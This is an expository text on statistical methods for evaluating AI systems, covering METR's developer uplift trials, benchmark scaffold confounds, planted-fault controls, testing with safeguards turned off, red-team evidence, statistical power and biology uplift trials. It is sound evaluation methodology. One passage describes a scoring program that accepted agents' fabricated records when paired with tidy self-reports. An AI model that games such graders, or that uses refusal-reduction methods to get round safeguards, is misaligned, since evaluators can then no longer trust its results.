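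The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers defined the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without, minus one, so +100% would mean that tasks took twice as long with AI allowed. The plain averages gave +34%. But the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated +19%, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. At +19%, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with AI allowed.

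| Source of the estimate | Change in task time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured against the no-AI arm | +19% |

After weeks of experience, the developers' estimate of how much time AI had saved them was almost the same as their forecast, and about 39 points away from the measurement. A company that had asked its developers instead of using a control would have recorded a 20% time saving.

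Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown in their trial and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and how often the AI's output needed correction. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The evidence was unclear for ten explanations and pointed against six. Screen recordings showed AI use in only three of 54 checked tasks where the rules forbade it. In 16.4% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers didn't use it, so the 19% slowdown is the effect of having access to AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it.

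The slowdown is less certain than the error in people's beliefs, because the lower end of the interval, +2%, is close to no effect but far from −20%. METR (2025) therefore considered presenting the misjudgement as the headline finding, but led with the slowdown because it was a real measurement that went against the organisation's own expectations.

All 246 tasks also came from 16 people doing one kind of work. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, put the probability of a true slowdown at 66% to 79%. If results varied between studies as much as they do in medical and economic trials, a repeat study's result could be anywhere from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase.

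### Why the 19% is now history

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures an unreliable guide to the real effect because the no-AI arm had started to break down.

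Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, so the measured speed-up is likely to be too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task had taken.

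*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, tried to fill in the missing developers and tasks using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

METR then changed the control. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI for the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. Some used Anthropic's Fable 5 and others the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, participants could not hold back unsuitable tasks and did not have to work without AI.

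The drawback is that the 1.8 is relative to an older model, Opus 4.6, which is itself newer than any model the developers used in the first trial. A director can't compare the 1.8 with the 19% slowdown, because the two figures have different baselines.

The 19% figure comes from tools that developers have since replaced several times, and METR believes that developers gain more from current ones. The trial remains useful as evidence that experienced people can misjudge the effect of a tool they use every day. Self-reported gains are still much higher than any measured in a trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early this year, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The gap may come from newer tools, a different group of people and differences in what people count. METR distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value, and shows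 that these can differ widely when people switch to work that AI does well. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value gained of any group in the survey.

### No control, no causal claim

The developer trial is an example of a more general argument, which has four steps:

1. To say that AI caused a result is to say that the result would have been different without the AI.
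2. Nobody can observe the same case both with the AI and without it, so testers have to estimate one of the two.
3. Testers who have no control must take that estimate from memory, expert opinion or an earlier period, and any of these can be badly wrong without a sign of it in the result.
4. A result without a control therefore can't support a causal claim.

METR's trial is good evidence that memory and expert opinion can mislead. Comparisons with earlier periods can mislead too. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 software developers before and after AI agents arrived in their projects and found that their reviews of each other's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so the before-and-after change alone doesn't show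 that trust in AI made developers careless.

Awan used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the group without AI from the change over the same period in the group with it. The apparent decline in reviewing then disappeared, but developers' descriptions of their code changes were still 76.8% longer, and smaller improvements in testing also remained.

The case for a control is weakest when it is obvious what would have happened without the agent. If the invented bank's payment log shows that the agent issued a refund, met a time-out and issued it again, the bank doesn't need a comparison group to conclude that the agent caused the second payment. Controls can also come from non-randomised data. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using firms that had not yet adopted them as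 controls for those that had. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output, partly because people took longer to review the code that agents wrote.

Weaker comparisons give less stable answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly compared Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the result as progress at roughly twice the previous rate on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's estimate that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration is tentative, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

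Some decisions don't need a causal claim. The invented committee's limit of one harmful error per 10,000 conversations concerns only how often errors happen, so the testers can check it without a comparison group. The project team's promise that the agent will reduce complaints is a causal claim. The bank could test it cheaply during a limited launch by randomly choosing the 1% of customers who get the agent and comparing their complaint rate with everyone else's. If customers chose for themselves, confident users of technology would probably volunteer first, and they may complain less anyway.

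### The software around the model

An AI agent is a model plus a good deal of ordinary software, often called a scaffold, that passes requests to tools, tries again after a failure and submits the result. A benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together, so a reader who credits it to the model alone may be wrong.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own published benchmark, ComtradeBench. Agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no AI scored 96.8.

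The script did well because the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, whichever model was attached. The scoring program had a separate fault. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report but never compared the records with the right answers.

The researchers then ran an ablation in which they removed the scaffold's help, so that each model had to make these decisions itself, and replaced the scoring program with one that checked the records. They ran seven models through all four combinations of old and new scaffold and scoring. Every model tied under the old scaffold, even with the better scoring, and the real differences appeared only when both changed. In that condition, scores across eight models ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. The zeros may partly reflect the work of copying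 out every record, which the researchers could not separate from bad decisions.

ComtradeBench is an artificial exercise, but scaffolds also affect scores on τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice among its four standard scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed which models ranked highest.

The researchers suggest that testers either hand the decisions back to the model or keep the scaffold and describe the score as a result for the whole system. The second option is enough for the invented bank if it buys and launches one complete agent. It isn't enough if the bank is choosing between two models and tests each in its supplier's own software, because the higher score may be due to better software. For the same reason, a score from the developer's model report doesn't apply to an agent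 that the bank has built with different software.

### Planted faults and clean cases

Zhang and colleagues also tested the old scoring program. They submitted invented records with a tidy report, which scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. These were positive controls because the researchers knew the submissions were bad. The program failed to detect this. For a negative control, they submitted correct records with a self-report that contradicted them, and the score fell by 0.398.

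A safety test needs the same check. If testers find no leaks of customer data, the agent may be safe, or the testers may be using a test that would have missed a leak. To tell these apart, they can plant a known fault and report how often the test finds it.

The invented bank can plant faults in two places. Its testers can slip transcripts with known harmful errors into the pile that the graders mark, which shows how well the graders work. They can also build a deliberately broken version of the agent and run the whole test on it. Suppose this version pays a refund twice whenever the payment system times out. It still gets a clean result, because the testers leave out every conversation that ends in a time-out. Planted transcripts would not have exposed this gap, because they only test the grading.

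The detection rate also changes how to read the main result. Suppose the invented bank's graders mark 2,000 ordinary conversations and flag 30 as harmful. Mixed in are 40 transcripts with planted errors, of which they flag 32, and 500 that experts have checked and found clean, of which they flag five. The graders therefore catch 80% of real errors and raise a false alarm on 1% of clean conversations. The standard correction is:

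true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.6%, which is roughly 13 conversations in 2,000. About 20 of the 30 flags were probably false alarms, and the graders probably missed two or three real errors. Using only the positive control would have given an estimate of 30 / 0.8, or about 38 conversations.

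The correction is rough because it is based on 40 planted errors and five false alarms. The 80% detection rate has an interval of about 65% to 90%. If errors occurred at the threshold rate of one in 10,000, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about a hundred false flags for every real error, so the invented bank would need a person to check each flagged conversation.

Planted faults are also often easier to find than natural ones. A tester who plants a $5,000 refund on a $50 purchase will get a high detection rate but learn little about whether graders catch refunds that are wrong by $12. It is better to copy errors from real complaints, not tell the graders which errors are planted, and report the detection rate for each kind of error.

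### Safeguards on and off

Testers can leave the safeguards on to measure how often the whole product causes harm, or turn them off to measure what the model would do if the safeguards failed or somebody got round them. A committee needs to know which test a result comes from, because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

The invented bank has a block on refunds to unfamiliar accounts. Testers play 500 customers who try to divert a refund, and they run two candidate agents with the block on and off, using simulated money.

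| | Wrong refunds, block on | Wrong refunds, block off |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent B** | 1 | 60 |

With the block on, the agents look the same. But agent A rarely attempts a wrong refund, so the block does little, while agent B depends on it almost entirely. If an engineer disables the block during an upgrade, agent B immediately becomes dangerous. A committee might still approve agent B, but it would want an alarm on the block and a rule that refunds stop whenever the block is off.

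The same distinction applies to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. A model that refuses every request scores zero, even if it has the skill and would use it for someone who words the request differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates safeguard testing from ability testing, and notes that testers measuring the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals. Without that adjustment, a low score may show only that the model refused. A high score with the safeguards off also doesn't mean that the released product is dangerous.

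### Costs, scarce experts and tasks that nobody does

Developers' pay for the hours in METR's first trial came to roughly $74,000, not counting any analysis. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, puts the cost of timing people on 50 one-hour tasks at about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. METR expects trials to become more expensive as models improve, because work without AI will take longer relative to work with it.

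But most of the controls in this section don't need a trial. Rerunning a test with the safeguard off, planting faults and running a simple script on the benchmark take mainly computing time and a few days of a tester's work. Even the invented bank's staff baseline takes one person about 13 hours at eight minutes a case, and the bank can reuse it for later versions of the agent as long as the cases stay unchanged and private. Expense is a good reason for a small bank not to run its own randomised trial, but a poor reason to give a committee a paper with no comparison at all.

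The shortage of experts is harder to get round. If only a handful of people in the world can do a task, a baseline from three of them has a very wide margin of error, and they may well disagree about the right answer. Testers can then compare against a different group, as biology trials do when they compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, because the same model may add a lot for one and almost nothing for another. A novice baseline can't show whether the model matches an expert, so the summary has to name the comparison group.

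For some tasks there may be no fair human comparison. No employee can hold a thousand conversations at once, and a person given a month to do what an agent does in ten minutes may have enough time but is working under very different conditions. The difficulty grows as models take on longer work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can instead compare a system with an older model, as in METR's pilot, or with the same system with a part removed. These comparisons can support a claim that the new system is better than the old one or that a safeguard works, but not a claim that the system is better than staff. A committee that reads "better than our staff" should ask which staff, how many of them, and how long they had.

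## Null results: what finding nothing shows

Some comparisons find no difference, and many tests for harm find no harm. Suppose the invented bank's supplier repairs the refund agent, the testers run 520 fresh conversations, and the graders find no harmful errors. The project team then writes "no harmful errors found" in the committee paper. That is true, but it doesn't show that the agent meets the committee's limit of one harmful error per 10,000 conversations. Showing that would take nearly sixty times as many clean conversations.

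### Null, negative and inconclusive results

A null result means that a test for an effect or harm did not detect it. A negative result counts against what the developer or sponsor hoped to show. An inconclusive result does not distinguish between the possibilities that matter for the decision. People often mix up these terms, partly because doctors call a test "negative" when it finds no disease. When an AI evaluation tests for harm, a null result is usually what the sponsor wants.

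The bank's test found no harmful errors in 520 conversations. This is a null result, but whether it is also inconclusive depends on the error rate the directors need to rule out. An agent that made harmful errors in 1% of conversations would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of getting through 520 without one, so the result is strong evidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%. But the committee's actual limit is 1 in 10,000. An agent with ten times that error rate would still have a 59% chance of a clean run, so the result is very little evidence that the agent meets the limit.

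A null result can also be negative. Suppose the project team promised that the agent would cut complaints by 20%, and a randomised launch finds no reduction. This counts against the promise if the launch included enough customers to detect a 20% cut. A launch with only a few hundred customers, most of whom would never have complained anyway, does not adequately test the promise. Some negative results are not null, such as the slowdown detected in METR's first developer trial.

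The hardest case is a result that looks bad but isn't decisive. Three harmful errors in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 1.5 per 10,000, which is above the limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 10,000. The test is therefore inconclusive on whether the agent meets the limit, though it disproves any claim that the agent never makes such errors. The agent shouldn't launch with refund powers on this evidence.

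### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

The statement "we found no evidence of harm" describes the search, and someone who had run no tests could truthfully write it. It is a fallacy to read it as "we found evidence of no harm", which is a claim about the agent.

Scientists make the same mistake with ordinary significance tests, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, notes that such a test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, researchers keep reporting "no difference" despite long-standing warnings, perhaps because they often need to show that an effect is absent.

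Finding nothing can be evidence that nothing is there, despite the usual slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered the survey, burglary is at least rare there. If 10% answered, the same zero is much weaker evidence. When a study claims that a drug caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, suggests asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Both questions work for the bank's agent if "conversations" replaces "patients".

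### The rule of three

The number of clean trials sets an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose the agent makes a harmful error with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p.
2. The chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.
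3. For 95% confidence, find the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would be rarer still.
4. Solving for p gives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*.
5. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np ≈ 3, and the bound is close to 3/n.

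For 520 clean conversations, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. Over a million conversations, an error rate at that bound would produce about 5,700 harmful errors, while the committee's limit is 100. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 clean conversations (29,956 by the exact formula).

The bound is not an estimate of the error rate. An agent with no errors in 520 conversations may have a true rate far below the bound, but the test is too small to show it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975, warns that it can overstate the frequency of side effects that nobody has seen.

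A good agent can also fail a test that requires 30,000 conversations without an error. If its true error rate is half the limit, it passes only 22% of the time. Even at a tenth of the limit, it fails about one time in four. The testers can plan for this by fixing in advance a larger test that allows some errors. If they allow one error, they need about 47,000 conversations to reach the same bound.

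The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every error. If they catch 80%, as in the test with planted errors, the bound for 520 conversations rises to 0.72%. If those conversations are variations on a few dozen scenarios, the bound is higher still.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers another way to weigh a clean result. It starts from two hypotheses about a model. On the riskier one, a share p of test prompts produces a harmful answer. On the safer one, the share is half as large, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its chance under the safer one. For a clean result on n prompts it is:

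likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The odds a person should give the riskier hypothesis after the test are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a director at the invented bank thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. If p is 1 in 100, 520 clean conversations give a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the riskier hypothesis falls from 50% to about 7%. If p is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls to 43%. At the committee's figure of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.97 and the probability falls only to 49%.

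Kaur expresses the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, and compares a run of 520 prompts that produced no harmful answers with a run that produced one.

| Harm rate on the riskier hypothesis | Clean run, in bits | One harmful answer, in bits | What the one harmful answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.779 | 2.772 | Safer hypothesis |
| 1 in 200 | 1.882 | 0.879 | Safer hypothesis |
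| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Riskier hypothesis |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.963 | Riskier hypothesis |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | Riskier hypothesis |

Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. When a harm is common, its absence from a few hundred prompts is surprising and therefore informative. With 520 prompts, the clean run is the stronger evidence when the harm rate is above about 1 in 750. At a rate of 1 in 100, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards safety, and Kaur finds no claim that strong in any current model report.

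That argument is sound, but the comparison with a single failure is easy to misread. In the top two rows of the table, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts several. As Kaur notes, a single failure favours the riskier hypothesis only when that hypothesis puts the rate below about 1 in 375. A clean run outweighs such a failure only when the rate is also above about 1 in 750. Even then, a reproduced failure still shows that the model can produce the harmful answer.

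### Where no feasible test is enough

For rare harms, the number of clean prompts needed grows quickly. Kaur calculates it for several standards of evidence:

| What the clean run has to achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of a clean run at this rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
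| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If testers can run at most N prompts and want the ratio to fall to τ (tau), the lowest harm rate they can test for is about −ln τ / (N/2). With 100,000 prompts and a modest target of halving the odds, that is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Some catastrophic misuse may be that rare, though nobody has measured the rates.

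The limit of 100,000 tests is an assumption about budgets, and a bank that simulates customers by computer might run more. Even 100,000 tests are enough to check the committee's limit of 1 in 10,000, although the strictest standard uses nearly all of them.

Kaur derives the target, τ, from the decision. It is 1 divided by the product of the prior odds that the system is unsafe and the loss ratio, which is how many times worse it is to launch an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If the invented bank's directors set the loss ratio at ten and start from even odds, τ is 0.1 and they need 46,049 clean conversations. But if they start out thinking the agent is ten times likelier to be safe than unsafe, τ is 1 and they need no test under this formula. A committee that uses this method should write down its starting odds and have someone outside the project team challenge them.

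### Attacks that separate good systems from bad ones

Evaluators can strengthen a clean result by choosing better attacks as well as by running more prompts. Red teams (people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) often report their attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out a harmful answer. Kaur argues that this rate can't show how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides. That depends on the attack's discrimination, the gap between how often it works on an unsafe system and how often it works on an acceptable one.

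| Method | Works on an unsafe system | Works on an acceptable system | Trials | Evidence if nothing is found, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 prompts | 0.38 |
| Discriminating attack | 90% | 10% | 1 campaign | 3.17 |
| Undiscriminating attack | 90% | 85% | 5 campaigns | 2.92 |

A failed attack campaign is stronger evidence of safety when the attack succeeds much more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one such failure. Five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that if the attack works just as often on unsafe systems but also often works on safe ones. If an attack succeeded 90% of the time on both, its failure would not be evidence either way. These rates are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them on real attacks.

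An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from the beginning with a different attacker or random seed. Counting the messages as a hundred trials would make a null result look far stronger than it is.

To find out how often the method works on an unsafe system, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. The rate on acceptable systems is even harder to establish, because someone must first be sure that a system is acceptable.

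### Eight test suites and nine documents

Kaur then checked eight widely used test suites against these standards. They range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench has 520. Seven of the eight are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a harmful answer. None is large enough to meet that threshold for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would have a 59% chance of finishing AdvBench without a harmful answer, and a 73% chance on another suite, StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

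Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. If one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The audit assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, and it puts different kinds of tests on one scale. For example, XSTest, one of the eight, measures whether models refuse harmless requests. Kaur acknowledges both limitations, and neither affects the main finding that suites of this size are adequate for harms of 1 in 100 but far too small for harms of 1 in 10,000.

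Prompts in the test suites also differ from what people type. Kaur compared two suites with 9,089 real user queries and found the suite prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This matters for claims about everyday use, but it is little evidence about deliberate attackers, because no large public collection of their messages exists.

In a preliminary review of nine published documents, including reports on GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows why this matters. Of 328 prompts, four drew a response that the graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt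 and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can work out the rate per response, which is the more relevant rate for users.

Kaur's remedy is a reporting template with 22 fields, one copy for each type of harm. Most of the fields cover information that a laboratory already holds. The main ones would look like this for the invented bank:

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
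| Type of harm | Wrong payments and disclosures in customer chat |
| Method and unit of counting | Scripted customers; one conversation |
| Trials and harms | 520 and 0 |
| Correlation between related conversations | Not measured |
| Upper bound, 95% confidence | 0.57%, about 1 in 174 |
| Success of the method on a known unsafe agent | Not measured |
| Likelihood ratio at the committee's limit | 0.97 |
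| Claim the test supports | Fewer than about 1 harmful error in 174 conversations like these |

A director learns more from the two "not measured" entries than from the zero. To complete the final field, someone on the project team also has to write down the claim, and here it is plainly not the one the committee asked for.

### Statistical power

So far the test has counted harms in a single system. A trial with a control looks for a difference between two groups, and statistical power plays the role that sample size plays in the single-system test. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. When the invented bank compared two agents on separate sets of 100 questions, it observed a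 gap of 4 points. The standard error of the difference was 5 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of 14 points or more.

Statistical power became a public dispute in AI safety in January 2024, when OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study tested whether GPT-4, now long out of date, helped people find dangerous biological information. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use the internet alone. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

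"At most" implies an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant result doesn't establish. OpenAI said that with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects. Marcus, criticizing the company's analysis, argued that groups of 25 could not rule out an important effect.

Critics also objected to the correction for multiple comparisons. When researchers run many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they set a stricter standard for each. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. It conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this the core objection. He also thought that OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, neither of which had tested whether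 anyone could carry out an attack, may have overstated their conclusions. In a study of 15 small teams, RAND had found no significant difference between those with and without chatbots.

The correction reduces false alarms but makes tests miss more real effects. That trade-off usually suits science, where a false discovery can mislead a field for years. OpenAI pointed out that a safety test may need the opposite, because missing a real danger can do much more harm than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) still recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims that AI caused an effect. A trial needs about 70% more participants to keep 80% power at that threshold, and without them it is more likely to miss a real harm.

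### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work rather than written answers. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people). Before the trial began, they registered its main endpoint, the outcome on which they would judge it, as completing all three core tasks in a sequence.

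Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the task. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial's power was far lower. They later calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

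The nonsignificant result therefore did not show that AI gave novices no help. Hong and colleagues wrote that AI "did not substantially increase" completion. That describes the counts fairly but is too strong a claim about the true effect, since the interval includes more than a doubling. Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

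After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end happens to match that of the main result, but this estimate is for single tasks, not the full sequence. The trial's organisers described the results more carefully to the public in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, writing that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure and that the results suggested a positive trend.

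The group with AI had a success rate of 5.2%, with an interval of about 2% to 13%, so the 40% in the trial's plan is very unlikely to be right for these people and these models. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. In the companion survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

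The null result also applies only to the outcome measured. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. A summary that says "AI does not help novices with biology" would contradict this result, and one that says "AI quadruples novices' biology skills" would wrongly extend it to laboratory work.

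Righetti adds that a trial may understate how much AI helps people outside it. Participants were still learning to use the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to get help with a problem. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The results describe novices using mid-2025 tools. A committee judging a late-2026 model can use them as a baseline for unaided novices, but not as reassurance about the new model.

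### Equivalence tests

Researchers who want to show that an effect is too small to matter can test for that directly. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the most common method, two one-sided tests. In practice it comes down to these steps:

1. Before the trial, decide the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Run the trial and compute a 90% interval for the effect. (Each of the two tests allows a 5% error, which is why the interval is 90%.)
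3. If the whole interval lies inside the range of effects too small to matter, conclude that any effect is negligible.
4. If the interval extends beyond that range, don't draw that conclusion.

The laboratory trial shows how much depends on the first step. The difference between the two groups was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard method gives a 90% interval from about −8 to +5 points. Righetti mentions 15 points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. If 15 points is the smallest effect that matters, the trial passes an equivalence test. If the smallest effect that matters is a doubling of the success rate, the trial fails, because the interval for the ratio extends past 2. The right measure depends on the danger. If very many people might try, a rise from 6% to 12% could matter a great deal.

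The 15-point margin in this example was also chosen after the trial, so it doesn't meet Lakens's condition. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats margins chosen this way as exclusion bounds, which rule out effects above a certain size without declaring the two conditions equivalent. If a bound is larger than any reasonable choice of the smallest effect that matters, the paper reports the result as inconclusive instead of null.

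Some AI researchers now state, for every null result, whether it rules out a large effect or leaves the question unresolved. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models give in to users too readily, reports one "confirmed null", an effect within 4.5 points of zero on 196 questions. It treats a similar comparison with fewer questions as unresolved because the effect could be as large as 15.2 points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls its null results "bounded absence" and gives the sample size with each one, because a null result rules out only effects that the design could have detected.

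Very large tests have the reverse problem, because an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen. A committee could then hear that an update "significantly" changed the error rate when the change makes no practical difference. Equivalence testing helps here too, because it tests whether an effect is too small to matter.

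An equivalence test makes the developer responsible for producing evidence of safety. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's help with weapons planning as material only if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. The size requirement prevents alarms over trivial effects, but the significance requirement means that a trial that is too small will rarely find material help, even if the model provides it. If nothing more is required to show safety, the developer benefits from a weak test. Under an equivalence test, a small trial produces a wide interval and fails to show safety, so the developer has a reason to pay for a bigger one.

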